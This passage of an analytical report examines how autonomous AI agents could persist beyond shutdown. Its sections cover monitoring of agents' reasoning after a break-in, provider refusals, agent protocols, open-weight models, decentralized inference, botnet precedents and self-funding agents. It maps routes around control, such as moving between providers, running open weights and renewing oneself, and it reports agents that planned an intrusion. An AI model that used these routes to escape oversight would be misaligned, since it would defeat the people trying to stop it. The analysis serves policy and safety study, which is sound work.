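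OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of what its models write as they reason. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents had discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but the company is judging in hindsight. An alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

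### Competing providers and lawful users

Most shutdowns would be harder than this one, in which a single company owned the model and the computers and ran the test. Hyperdimensional predicts that later groups of agents may combine models from several developers and run on dozens of cloud companies' computers. If one provider then refused to serve them, only some of the agents would stop, and the rest could replace those that had.

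The chance of stopping an agent falls quickly as it gains alternatives. Suppose that each provider has a probability $q$ of recognizing and refusing the agent, independently of the others. If the agent can use $k$ providers, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$P = q^k$$

With $q = 0.9$, this is 90 percent for one provider, 73 percent for three and 35 percent for ten. Providers could do better by sharing warnings, so that one detection leads to several refusals. But they are competitors, and a company that turns away a paying customer may just send that customer to a rival. The agent keeps running if even one provider ignores the warnings.

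Making every provider quick to refuse would create a different problem, because nearly all agents are probably doing lawful work. Suppose that a provider has one million agent accounts, of which 100 are harmful. A detector finds 99 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. The share of flagged accounts that are really harmful is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 100}{0.99 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}900} \approx 9\%$$

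The provider would catch 99 harmful agents and cut off about 1,000 innocent customers. If providers shared their lists automatically, those customers could lose access to every major model at once. They would have to appeal after the harm was done, like the owner of a wallet that Tether has frozen.

A detector's mistakes do more harm to lawful users as people come to rely on agents for their work, and a provider can also cut off customers for commercial reasons. It is therefore better for providers to pause suspicious activity briefly and have a person review it before they close an account or warn other companies. The off-switch then depends on the reviewer's judgment, and on 27 June OpenAI's reviewers let the agents continue.

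## Open agent protocols and open-weight models

An AI agent is easiest to stop when it depends on one company for its model and on a few services for everything else. Open agent protocols make it easier to replace a lost tool, partner or payment service. Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, let an agent keep running after a provider closes its account.

A protocol is a document and a model's weights are a file, so neither does anything until somebody runs software that uses it. Nobody can recall either one once enough people have copies, but companies can still withdraw the machines and services that run that software.

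### What the protocols standardize

An *agent protocol* is a published standard by which agents find, address, instruct or pay each other and their tools.

| Protocol | What it standardizes | Who created it | Who governs it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent connects to tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation; two lead maintainers have the final say |
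| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other and hand over tasks | Google | Agentic AI Foundation |
| ERC-8004 | How agents register an identity and receive reviews on a blockchain | Ethereum developers | Ethereum's public proposal process |
| x402 | How one program pays another over the web | Coinbase | x402 Foundation |

Suppose an agent needs a contract translated. It searches an ERC-8004 registry for translation agents and reads their reviews. Each translation agent can publish an *agent card*, which describes what it does and how to reach it. The first agent picks one, sends it the job through A2A, and can check whether the job is in progress, completed or failed. The translation agent uses MCP to open a dictionary and the client's files. It collects payment through x402 by answering the request with a price, and the first agent repeats the request with the payment attached.

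These standards don't share a central server. A2A, for example, relies on ordinary web security, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its agents therefore use the same kinds of addresses, certificates and access keys as websites, and can lose them in the same ways. Agents also aren't tied to x402, which Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) describes as one of at least two competing payment standards.

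### Who controls the standards

MCP and A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* explains that a governing board handles the foundation's strategy and budget, while a technical committee approves and reviews projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations, including direct competitors, support A2A and would not stay together if one of them controlled it.

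Decision-making is more concentrated in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under its governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any decision and are administrators of all the project's infrastructure. Only they can propose changes to the rules, and those changes need approval from two thirds of the core maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company. One lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, helped create the protocol. The announcement of the other's appointment, Model Context Protocol (2026), says that he works at Anthropic. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, but Anthropic still has more influence than the word "neutral" suggests.

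Even so, the lead maintainers can't switch off MCP. Its license lets anyone copy and modify the code, and installed copies would keep working if the project closed. The maintainers have more power over compatibility. The specification released in July 2026 changed how connections work, and an agent that nobody updates could gradually lose access to tools as tool operators stop supporting older versions. ZeroNet had a similar problem when Tor replaced its address format.

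The project's official software kits are another shared dependency. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads, but a faulty or malicious release could still reach many agents.

The x402 Foundation began work on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Circle, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). It manages the x402 standard's business affairs, while anyone can contribute to the technical work. Some of these companies can block an agent's payment through their own businesses, as card networks, payment processors or token issuers, but no member can block one by voting in the foundation.

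ERC-8004 differs from the others because it includes smart contracts that are already running. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) still lists the standard as a draft, but developers put its first registries on Ethereum in January 2026. Editing the draft wouldn't change those registries, though upgrading them might. Mantlescan shows that the identity registry on the Mantle blockchain uses an upgradeable proxy. *ERC-8004 in production*, a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, warns that when a chain has a single registry, the registry's owner controls every agent identity on that chain. If one person holds the upgrade key, the registry scores one on the smallest-number test. Agents listed in it would keep running after a hostile upgrade, but others might no longer be able to find or recognize them.

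### Which services have substitutes

| What a deployment relies on | Is there a substitute? | What switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| A listing in the official MCP registry | Yes, other registries or a direct address | Some visibility |
| A package repository | Yes, another repository or a saved copy | Automatic updates |
| A domain name or code-hosting account | Partly | The old name, and other agents' trust in it |
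| A stablecoin or payment processor | Partly | Any frozen money, and sellers who accept nothing else |

The MCP registry lists programs that give agents access to tools. Its maintainers can remove listings for spam, malicious code or impersonation (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But the registry holds only descriptions. The programs are stored in package repositories such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, or on their operators' servers, so an agent that already has the address of a delisted tool can still use it.

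Other registries can copy the official registry's list, and according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, developers should connect their applications to these copies instead of the original. Anthropic runs one, described in its *MCP Subregistry Server*. Removing an entry from the official registry therefore takes full effect only if the other registries also remove it.

Identities are harder to replace than listings. A tool's name in the registry is tied to a domain or a GitHub account, which prevents strangers from publishing under it. If the owner loses that domain or account, they can move the tool elsewhere but can't keep the name. Other agents then have to learn the new name and decide whether to trust it. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed agent cards, which could help an agent prove it is the same agent at a new address if it still has its key.

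A blockchain registry is supposed to solve this by giving each agent an identity that no website can withdraw. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all 173,473 ERC-8004 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Most didn't lead to a working agent. Only roughly 12,000, or 7 percent, had a valid registration file that named at least one service, and naming a service doesn't prove that it works. The share was 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base.

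An agent's blockchain entry usually links to its registration file. On Base, 27 percent of agents linked to an ordinary website, so the site's owner could delete the file. On BNB Smart Chain, 81 percent put the file's contents directly in the blockchain entry, where no website owner could delete them. Even these files list addresses for services that run outside the blockchain.

The reviews in the registry could in principle help businesses avoid harmful agents, much as Dean Ball hopes a system of permanent identifiers would. At the moment they are too easy to fake. The median cost of submitting a review was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. If an agent has $n$ reviews with an average score of $m$, a single reviewer can move the average to any target $\tau$ by submitting

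$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews and an average of 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The registry's summary function requires users to choose which reviewers to count, which would exclude an unknown attacker. However, Xiong and colleagues note that no system yet exists for deciding which reviewers deserve trust. They flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain, as apparently coordinated fake accounts. For now, the registry can't reliably exclude a bad agent, and a rival can lower a good one's rating for pennies.

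Payments are the easiest of these services for an outsider to block. Qu and colleagues write that a blockchain protocol can't disable a crypto wallet. That is true of the wallet's keys, but some issuers can freeze the tokens it holds. If Circle freezes an agent's address, for example, the agent can't spend its USDC through x402. It could pay in ether, which has no issuer, but only if the sellers it needs accept it.

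In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative fiction about agents whose owners have died, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine that nobody can delete an ownerless agent, so control moves to the services around it. Websites delist the agent, stablecoin issuers freeze its money, and data services refuse to answer it. Hu and Fangting also describe such an agent as impossible to kill, because anyone can revive it years later by refilling its wallet. That might be true of a simple smart contract, but an AI agent also needs a model, which a blockchain's validators don't run for it.

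### Why nobody can take back published weights

A publisher that withdraws an open-weight model can only delete its own copy and ask other websites to delete theirs. Everyone who downloaded the model still has a complete copy, which runs without contacting the publisher.

One surviving copy is enough, because it can produce any number of identical ones. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each has an independent 1 percent chance of keeping the file for years. About 100 copies should survive, and the chance that none do is

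$$0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}$$

These chances aren't completely independent in practice. A court order to the largest hosting site could remove many public copies on the same day, but it would leave copies on private disks. Anyone with a private copy could share it through BitTorrent, and others could confirm it was genuine by comparing its *hash*, a short code computed from the file, with the one recorded for the original.

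The publisher also can't correct a released model. If researchers discover that it gives dangerous instructions, the publisher can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. People can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

### What the file needs in order to run

A model with $P$ parameters, each stored in $b$ bits, needs at least this many bytes of memory:

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

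Large open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, fill 525 GB. An *accelerator*, a processor designed for AI, may have 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights requires seven. Together they have 560 GB, which leaves 35 GB for the text the model is processing.

The table compares this with a small model of 8 billion parameters. Rental prices vary, so the costs are based on an assumed price of $2 an hour for each accelerator. The small model's costs are based on an assumed 300-watt graphics card and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

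| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 1.05 trillion | 8 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 525 GB | 4 GB |
| Hardware | Seven 80 GB accelerators | One consumer graphics card |
| Cost of running for a week | about $2,350 | about $8, plus the card |

The self-funding agent discussed earlier earned about $200 a week. To run the large model by itself on that income, it would have to rent accelerators for 17 cents an hour each, with nothing left for other expenses. It could save money by renting them only when it had work, or by using a cheaper machine that keeps the weights in ordinary memory and runs the model much more slowly.

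Commercial hosts can offer a large model for far less because many customers share the same machines. An agent that pays such a host doesn't need seven accelerators of its own, but the host can refuse to serve it. If the model is open-weight, several competing hosts can offer it, so an agent refused by one can move to another without losing any ability.

An agent that moves from one of the best closed models to an open one loses some ability. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is small for most purposes, and an agent that had been using an older or cheaper closed model might lose nothing.

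The gap could still matter to an agent that barely covers its costs, since a slightly higher failure rate could turn a small profit into a loss. The gap could also be wider than average on particular tasks. The four-month figure describes the best open models, which are usually too large for a home computer. An agent that could afford only the small model in the table would fall much further behind.

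### Specialized computers as a place to intervene

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) accept that open weights make a model harder to shut down, but deny that publishing a model gives everybody its full capabilities. They argue that running a large model at scale requires specialized computers, which cost more than most people can afford and usually sit in large data centers, so governments can intervene through the companies that own those computers.

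The argument that hardware needs would expose a deployment is persuasive for an operation that runs thousands of copies of a large model, because it would need many accelerators and somebody would notice the bill. It is less persuasive for a single agent, whose seven accelerators would be hard to distinguish from a hosting company's ordinary rentals. It hardly applies to a small model, since millions of people own a suitable graphics card.

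Kryś and colleagues warn that peer-to-peer networks could weaken this control even for large models. They distinguish *distributed training*, in which one organization trains a model across several data centers, from *decentralized training*, in which many people contribute computers and nobody coordinates the whole. A government can order the organization to stop a distributed run, but a fully decentralized run would have no obvious party to order, and the network could replace computers that dropped out.

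Until recently, slow connections made such training impractical. The copies of a model have to exchange what they have learned, traditionally after every training step. For a model of 10 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, that could mean sending 20 GB, which takes about 27 minutes over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. New methods reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500, which would cut the average delay in this example to about three seconds a step.

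By 2025, startups including Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. In one run, the computers synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, but their developers were mainly trying to prove that the method worked, so it isn't clear how much of the gap they could close. No training system was fully decentralized at that point, although some developers said this was their goal.

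These networks could also become much larger. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent computing power for scientific research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI involves very different calculations, so a volunteer network of that size might not be able to train a correspondingly large model. They expect large cloud companies to keep their lead, because these companies have far more hardware and can adopt the same methods.

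An agent that already has a model can keep running even if no one trains another. Decentralized training would become more important if companies stopped publishing weights. Existing models would remain available but fall further behind each year, while a community that could train its own would still get new ones.

*Inference*, or running a finished model, is what keeps an agent going from day to day. Suppose volunteers split the trillion-parameter model across home computers with 24 GB graphics cards. They would need at least 22. If each computer were independently online 99 percent of the time, all 22 would be available only

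$$0.99^{22} \approx 80\%$$

of the time. Storing each part on two computers would raise this to 99.8 percent. Speed is harder to improve, because each token the model writes has to pass through all 22 parts in turn. If each stage took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens would take about nine minutes. This would be far too slow for a conversation, but an agent working overnight might manage.

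If each part had two copies, the two volunteers holding the same part could stop the network by leaving together, so it would score two on the smallest-number test. However, the weights would still be public, so any other volunteer with a suitable card could download the missing part. To keep the model offline, an authority would have to find and remove volunteers faster than new ones joined.

### Whether open weights weaken control or strengthen defense

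A provider cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's machines. If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had come from an open-weight model on rented machines, there would have been no equivalent of OpenAI to shut it down. Investigators would have had to identify each hosting company involved, and the attackers could have restarted the same model elsewhere.

The same independence helps defenders. A security team investigating an attack has to give its model real malware and stolen data, and a provider's filters may wrongly flag the request as an attack. With an open-weight model, the team can do this work on its own computers without sending confidential evidence to another company or risking its account. Outside researchers can also examine the weights directly, which they usually can't do with a closed model.

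Kryś and colleagues also see a political benefit, because cheap, collectively owned models could prevent a few companies or countries from controlling access to AI. They don't judge whether decentralization is good overall. They propose asking how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the leading models and good defenses are available.

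This is a sensible test, and it favors publishing small models, which add little to what is already in circulation. The test is harder to meet for the most capable models. A four-month gap gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can use an equally capable open model without supervision. But many computers would get those fixes late, as many did with the patch for the flaw Conficker exploited.

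## What made each system persist, compared

Some systems in this table run on machines whose owners chose to run them, while others run without the owners' knowledge.

| System | Who keeps copies running | Who pays | How instructions arrive | Who can change the code | What others stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Owners of infected PCs, unknowingly | The same owners | Daily domain names, later also peer-to-peer | Holder of the signing key | The operators' use of most domain names | Abandoned in 2009, about 500,000 infections in 2019 |
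| PlugX worm | Owners of infected PCs, unknowingly | The same owners | One fixed address | Whoever controls that address | Copies on thousands of computers | Survives elsewhere and on USB drives |
| Gameover Zeus | Owners of infected PCs, unknowingly | The same owners | Peer-to-peer, with backup domain names | Its operators | The operators' control | Many PCs still infected months later |
| Mozi | Owners of infected routers and cameras, unknowingly | The same owners | Peer-to-peer | Holder of the signing key | Most copies, for a time | Still spreading in 2025 |
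| Glupteba | Owners of infected PCs, unknowingly | The same owners | Web servers, with Bitcoin as a backup | Its operators | Its servers, for about six months | Rebuilt in 2022 |
| Tornado Cash pools | Validators | Users, through fees | Users' transactions | Nobody | Most people's easy access | Working, with far fewer users |
| Gnutella | Users | Users | Users' search requests | Developers of each program | LimeWire, its most popular program | Shrank quickly |
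| BitTorrent | Users | Users | Users' requests | Developers of each program | Individual websites | Still in use |
| Namecoin | Mostly Bitcoin miners | The miners, at little extra cost | Users' transactions | Developers, if miners and users agree | Nothing | Running, but little used |
| Spore.fun agents | Phala's network | Token buyers | The agents' own decisions | The developers | Some token launches | All 13 successors gone by May 2025 |
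| OpenClaw agents | Each agent's owner | The owner | Messages from the owner | The project's developers and each owner | Flat-fee access to Claude | In wide use |

### Persistence by neglect

The owners of the machines that host a neglected system act separately. Owners of computers infected with Conficker cleaned or replaced them independently, and Asghari and colleagues took the worm's steady decline as a sign that the owners did so at different times.

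Mozi apparently hasn't shrunk, though one would expect every neglected botnet to shrink as people replace their old machines. An update disabled most of its copies in 2023, but Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Earlier studies found around 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The comparison is rough because methods differed, but the update clearly did less lasting damage than it seemed to at the time.

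Mozi lasts because it keeps reinfecting devices. Each infection has its own identifying number, and half of these numbers disappeared within 10.4 hours. The average lifetime was 48.8 hours, or 2.03 days. If the botnet's size is steady, the hosts seen in a day are those already infected when the day began plus the new arrivals. With $\lambda$ new infections a day and an average lifetime of $W$ days, the daily count is $D = \lambda W + \lambda$, so

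$$\lambda = \frac{D}{W+1} = \frac{12{,}501}{2.03+1} \approx 4{,}100$$

The true number of new infections is probably lower, because the researchers saw a device only when it contacted one of their addresses, which makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. Many of the 4,100 may also be repeat infections of the same devices, since a reinfected device gets a new identifying number. Cleaning such a device achieves little unless someone also fixes the flaw that let Mozi in.

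New victims also appear. In September 2025 the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, vulnerable devices had joined its network. A neglected system therefore shrinks only if people retire or repair vulnerable machines faster than others connect more of them.

However, Mozi can't adapt on its own. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and no new version of the malware appeared during the ten-month study. Many infected devices still try to report to a web address that seems to be offline. An active operator would probably have added exploits for newer flaws and a working address, and whoever holds Mozi's key could still do so.

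Cleaning up neglected infections means reaching a very large number of owners who have no particular reason to listen. Finland may show how to do this well. Its national cybersecurity team, telecoms regulator and main internet providers have run a joint notification and cleanup program since 2005, and Asghari and colleagues describe the country's infection rates as consistently low. But some similarly wealthy countries without such programs also had few infections, so the program may be only part of the reason.

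### Persistence by participation

People who choose to run a system stay for as long as it is worth their trouble. If $b_i(N)$ is the benefit that participant $i$ gets from a network of $N$ people, and $c_i$ is the cost of taking part, that person stays while

$$b_i(N) \ge c_i$$

In most of these networks the benefit grows with $N$, so one person's departure can cause another's. Suppose a marketplace has 100 users. Half of them stay only if at least 80 others do, and the rest need only 20 others. If a lawsuit scares off 16 people, eight from each group, the remaining 84 all stay. If it scares off 24, twelve from each group, only 76 remain. The 38 of them who need 80 others then leave too, and only the other 38 stay.

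OpenBazaar unraveled this way, but Conficker couldn't have, because the owner of an infected PC doesn't care how many other PCs are infected.

Participants can also repair the systems they use. BitTorrent's developers replaced trackers with a shared directory, and volunteers kept ZeroNet working after its creator vanished. If an authority removes one part of such a system, people may build a substitute within weeks.

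Outsiders have had more success by making people less willing to take part. Sanctions made Tornado Cash riskier to use, and streaming made piracy less attractive. These measures would not work against Conficker, because the owners of infected computers never chose to run it. Removing BitTorrent from people's computers would also fail, since they would reinstall it.

LimeWire is an exception, because its maker could disable copies that people still wanted to use. Willing participants can keep a system running only if they don't depend on a particular company.

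### Systems that combine the two

Ethereum's validators run the blockchain willingly, but most of them probably don't care about the Tornado Cash pools that they run along with every other contract. Like an abandoned worm, the pools can't adapt, but they don't disappear as validators replace their computers, because every new machine runs them too. The pools should last as long as Ethereum does, unless enough validators agree to keep them out.

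Namecoin depends on a similar indifference among Bitcoin miners, who might stop supporting it if doing so became even slightly inconvenient.

Botnets with active operators combine neglect and participation differently. The owners of the infected computers are inattentive, while the operators work hard to keep control, which is how Glupteba could return after Google's action. Arrests and lawsuits put pressure on the operators but leave the machines infected. If the operators give up, a neglected botnet like Conficker remains.

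### Networks with hubs

A network's survival also depends on how its members connect. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were random and most nodes had about the same number. The other was *scale-free*, meaning that most nodes had very few links while a small number of *hubs* had a great many.

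Hubs form when newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that are already well connected. In the scale-free model, a newcomer links to node $i$, which has $k_i$ links, with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

The researchers removed nodes at random or starting with the most connected. They measured the average number of steps between two nodes and noted when the network broke into small fragments. They repeated the test on a map of the internet, in which each node was a whole network such as an internet provider's, and on a sample of web pages.

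| Network | Nodes removed at random | Most connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | No change in distance at 5% | Distance doubles at 5%, network breaks up at 18% |
| Random model | Distance rises steadily, network breaks up at 28% | About the same |
| Internet map (6,209 nodes) | No change in distance at 2.5% | Distance more than triples at 2.5%, network breaks up at 3% |
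| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Holds together at high rates of loss | Breaks up at 6.7% |

Random losses mostly hit nodes with few links, so they barely affect the rest of the network. An attacker who knows which nodes have the most links can do far more damage by removing the same number.

Mozi has something like these hubs. Each infected device keeps a list of 128 peers and retains those that continue to answer, so long-lived devices end up on many lists. Mohammed and colleagues identified 710 of them. About 97 percent of all nodes listed at least one of the 710 at some point. Just 83 devices, 0.02 percent of the network, stayed active throughout and appeared on the lists of 71 percent of the others.

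Mohammed and colleagues plausibly suggest that removing these devices could seriously disrupt the botnet, but a device that lists a hub among its 128 contacts doesn't necessarily depend on that hub. Other long-lived devices could also replace the hubs, whereas the nodes in the simulation formed no new links after an attack.

Gnutella's connections held up well even against systematic attacks. Its weak point was the company LimeWire, which wouldn't have appeared on a map of connections between computers. The hub result is therefore most useful when the map includes everything a system depends on. On such a map, Napster's index was a hub connected to every user, and OpenRouter is a hub for AI agents that have no other model account.

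The claim about the internet has drawn strong criticism. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue that the internet has no such hubs at its core. A router can handle only a limited amount of traffic, so the more links it has, the less capacity it can give each one. Engineers therefore put routers with a few fast links at the core. Any routers with a great many links are near the edge, where a failure cuts off only local users.

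Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks whose nodes had the same numbers of links. One had its most connected nodes in the center. The other followed the design of Abilene, an American academic network with core routers in 11 cities. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, and it performed far better after they removed its most important routers. Counting links therefore isn't enough to find a network's weak points.

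This criticism concerns routers, but the earlier study's internet map showed connections between whole networks, so the criticism challenges the study's conclusion more than its calculation. It also applies less to peer-to-peer software, which can connect any two computers without anyone laying a cable. Doyle and colleagues themselves note that links between web pages do not have the physical limits that routers do.

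Some researchers consider the internet much more vulnerable to parts that misbehave than to parts that disappear, and give worms as an example. PlugX and Mozi had a similar vulnerability. Taking individual machines offline barely affected them, but a valid command from an unexpected sender could disable every copy it reached.

### Forgotten agents

If a developer starts an AI agent on a rented server and abandons it without turning it off, the host keeps charging the developer's card until a payment fails, then shuts down the server. A forgotten worm doesn't depend on its creator's payments, because it runs on its victims' computers and they pay for the electricity anyway.

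How long the agent lasts depends partly on the size of the bill. A large company might pay $10 a month for years without asking what it was for. An agent that used a model around the clock at $1 an hour would cost about $730 a month, and somebody would probably ask about it sooner.

An agent on an office computer that nobody watches, using an open-weight model stored there, would be much more like a forgotten infection. It would have no separate bill and no provider to close its account. But Conficker had millions of copies and could spread to new machines, while this agent would end with its computer. If the computer had a 20 percent chance each year of being replaced or breaking down, the chance that the agent lasted ten years would be

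$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

An agent might stop being useful much earlier. A worm runs the same code even after ten years, but an agent adds to its memory and may change its own instructions. Qu and colleagues point out that agents often build on their own earlier output, so small mistakes can accumulate, and that agents' attempts to improve themselves can break what used to work. The websites and tools the agent relies on would also change.

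Hu and Fangting imagine a more worrying outcome, in which an agent outlives its owner and becomes like a feral animal, which keeps the abilities it had under human care but adapts to life without people. Nothing on a blockchain marks the owner's death, so an agent with its own wallet would carry on trading, and nobody would notice as its behavior drifted away from what the owner intended.

In Hu and Fangting's fiction, a 2035 technical standard requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent, a community votes on a new owner. The writers then look for ways to defeat their own rule. Criminals take over a living owner's agents by bribing witnesses to declare her dead. Eventually an agent buys false identity papers, hires people to pass the checks and becomes its own heir. Each weakness leads to stricter identity checks, which make a convincing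 false identity more valuable.

The story is useful for finding loopholes, but it can't show how likely any of this is. A simpler safeguard would be to make the agent stop unless its owner confirms every few months that it should continue. Namecoin names already lapse unless renewed. The safeguard wouldn't require anyone to prove a death, but it would work only if the developer wanted the agent to stop and the agent couldn't renew itself.

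### Agents that earn their own money

An agent that pays its own bills seems to need neither willing participants nor inattentive hosts. Qu and colleagues argue that it could sustain itself with profits from one narrow task, or from occasional good periods if it could save money or pause between them.

An agent that earns its own money still depends on the people the money comes from. If customers pay because they value its work, it lasts only as long as they keep paying, even though none of them means to keep it running. If it gets its money by fraud, it depends on victims who don't notice or can't stop it. Its host will probably be as indifferent to it as Ethereum's validators are to any one contract, as long as the bill is paid. Such an agent therefore persists through a new mixture of participation and neglect.

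An agent that earns money would be a third kind of system if it could also adapt by itself. An abandoned worm can't change, and BitTorrent changes only when people write new software. A fully self-sovereign agent, level 4 in Qu and colleagues' scheme, could look for new customers, hosts and methods without anyone choosing to maintain it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no such agent exists yet.

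The obvious target for action against such an agent would be its money. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give the agent a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine it or require it to carry insurance. They would also keep the people who profit from it liable, because otherwise developers could use the agent to avoid blame. This makes sense for an agent whose assets a court can reach, but it would do little about one that kept its savings in ether and had no identifiable developer.

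### What carries over to AI agents

| Precedent | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned botnets | Copies can outlast their operator if nobody looks for them | A worm costs its hosts almost nothing, but a model is expensive to run |
| Botnets with active operators | Operators can rebuild and prepare backups | Cutting off instructions may not stop an agent that makes its own decisions |
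| Immutable contracts | An agent's wallet and identity can last as long as the blockchain | Validators don't run the agent's model |
| File sharing | People can keep copying a model's weights | Storing a file is much cheaper than running it |
| Faded networks | An agent loses customers and tools as others move on | A capable agent might update itself |

The difference in running costs matters most. A worm that added 2 watts to a computer's power use would use about a third of a kilowatt-hour in a week, or about 5 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 300-watt graphics card in the earlier example would use about $7.56 of electricity in a week of running a small model, 150 times as much. It would also produce heat and noise and slow down the owner's other work.

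A heavy load on a computer doesn't guarantee that its owner will discover the intrusion. Glupteba mined cryptocurrency on its victims' computers, and many victims evidently didn't notice or didn't know what to do about it. But the heavier the load, the more likely an owner is to investigate. Most of the routers and cameras that Mozi infects don't have enough memory for even a small model. An intruder who used someone else's model account instead would run up a bill that the account holder could notice.

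Neglect therefore protects an AI agent much less than it protected Conficker. That difference will shrink as models become cheaper to run. If an agent added only a few cents to a monthly electricity bill, the computer's owner would have as little reason to look for it as for an old worm.
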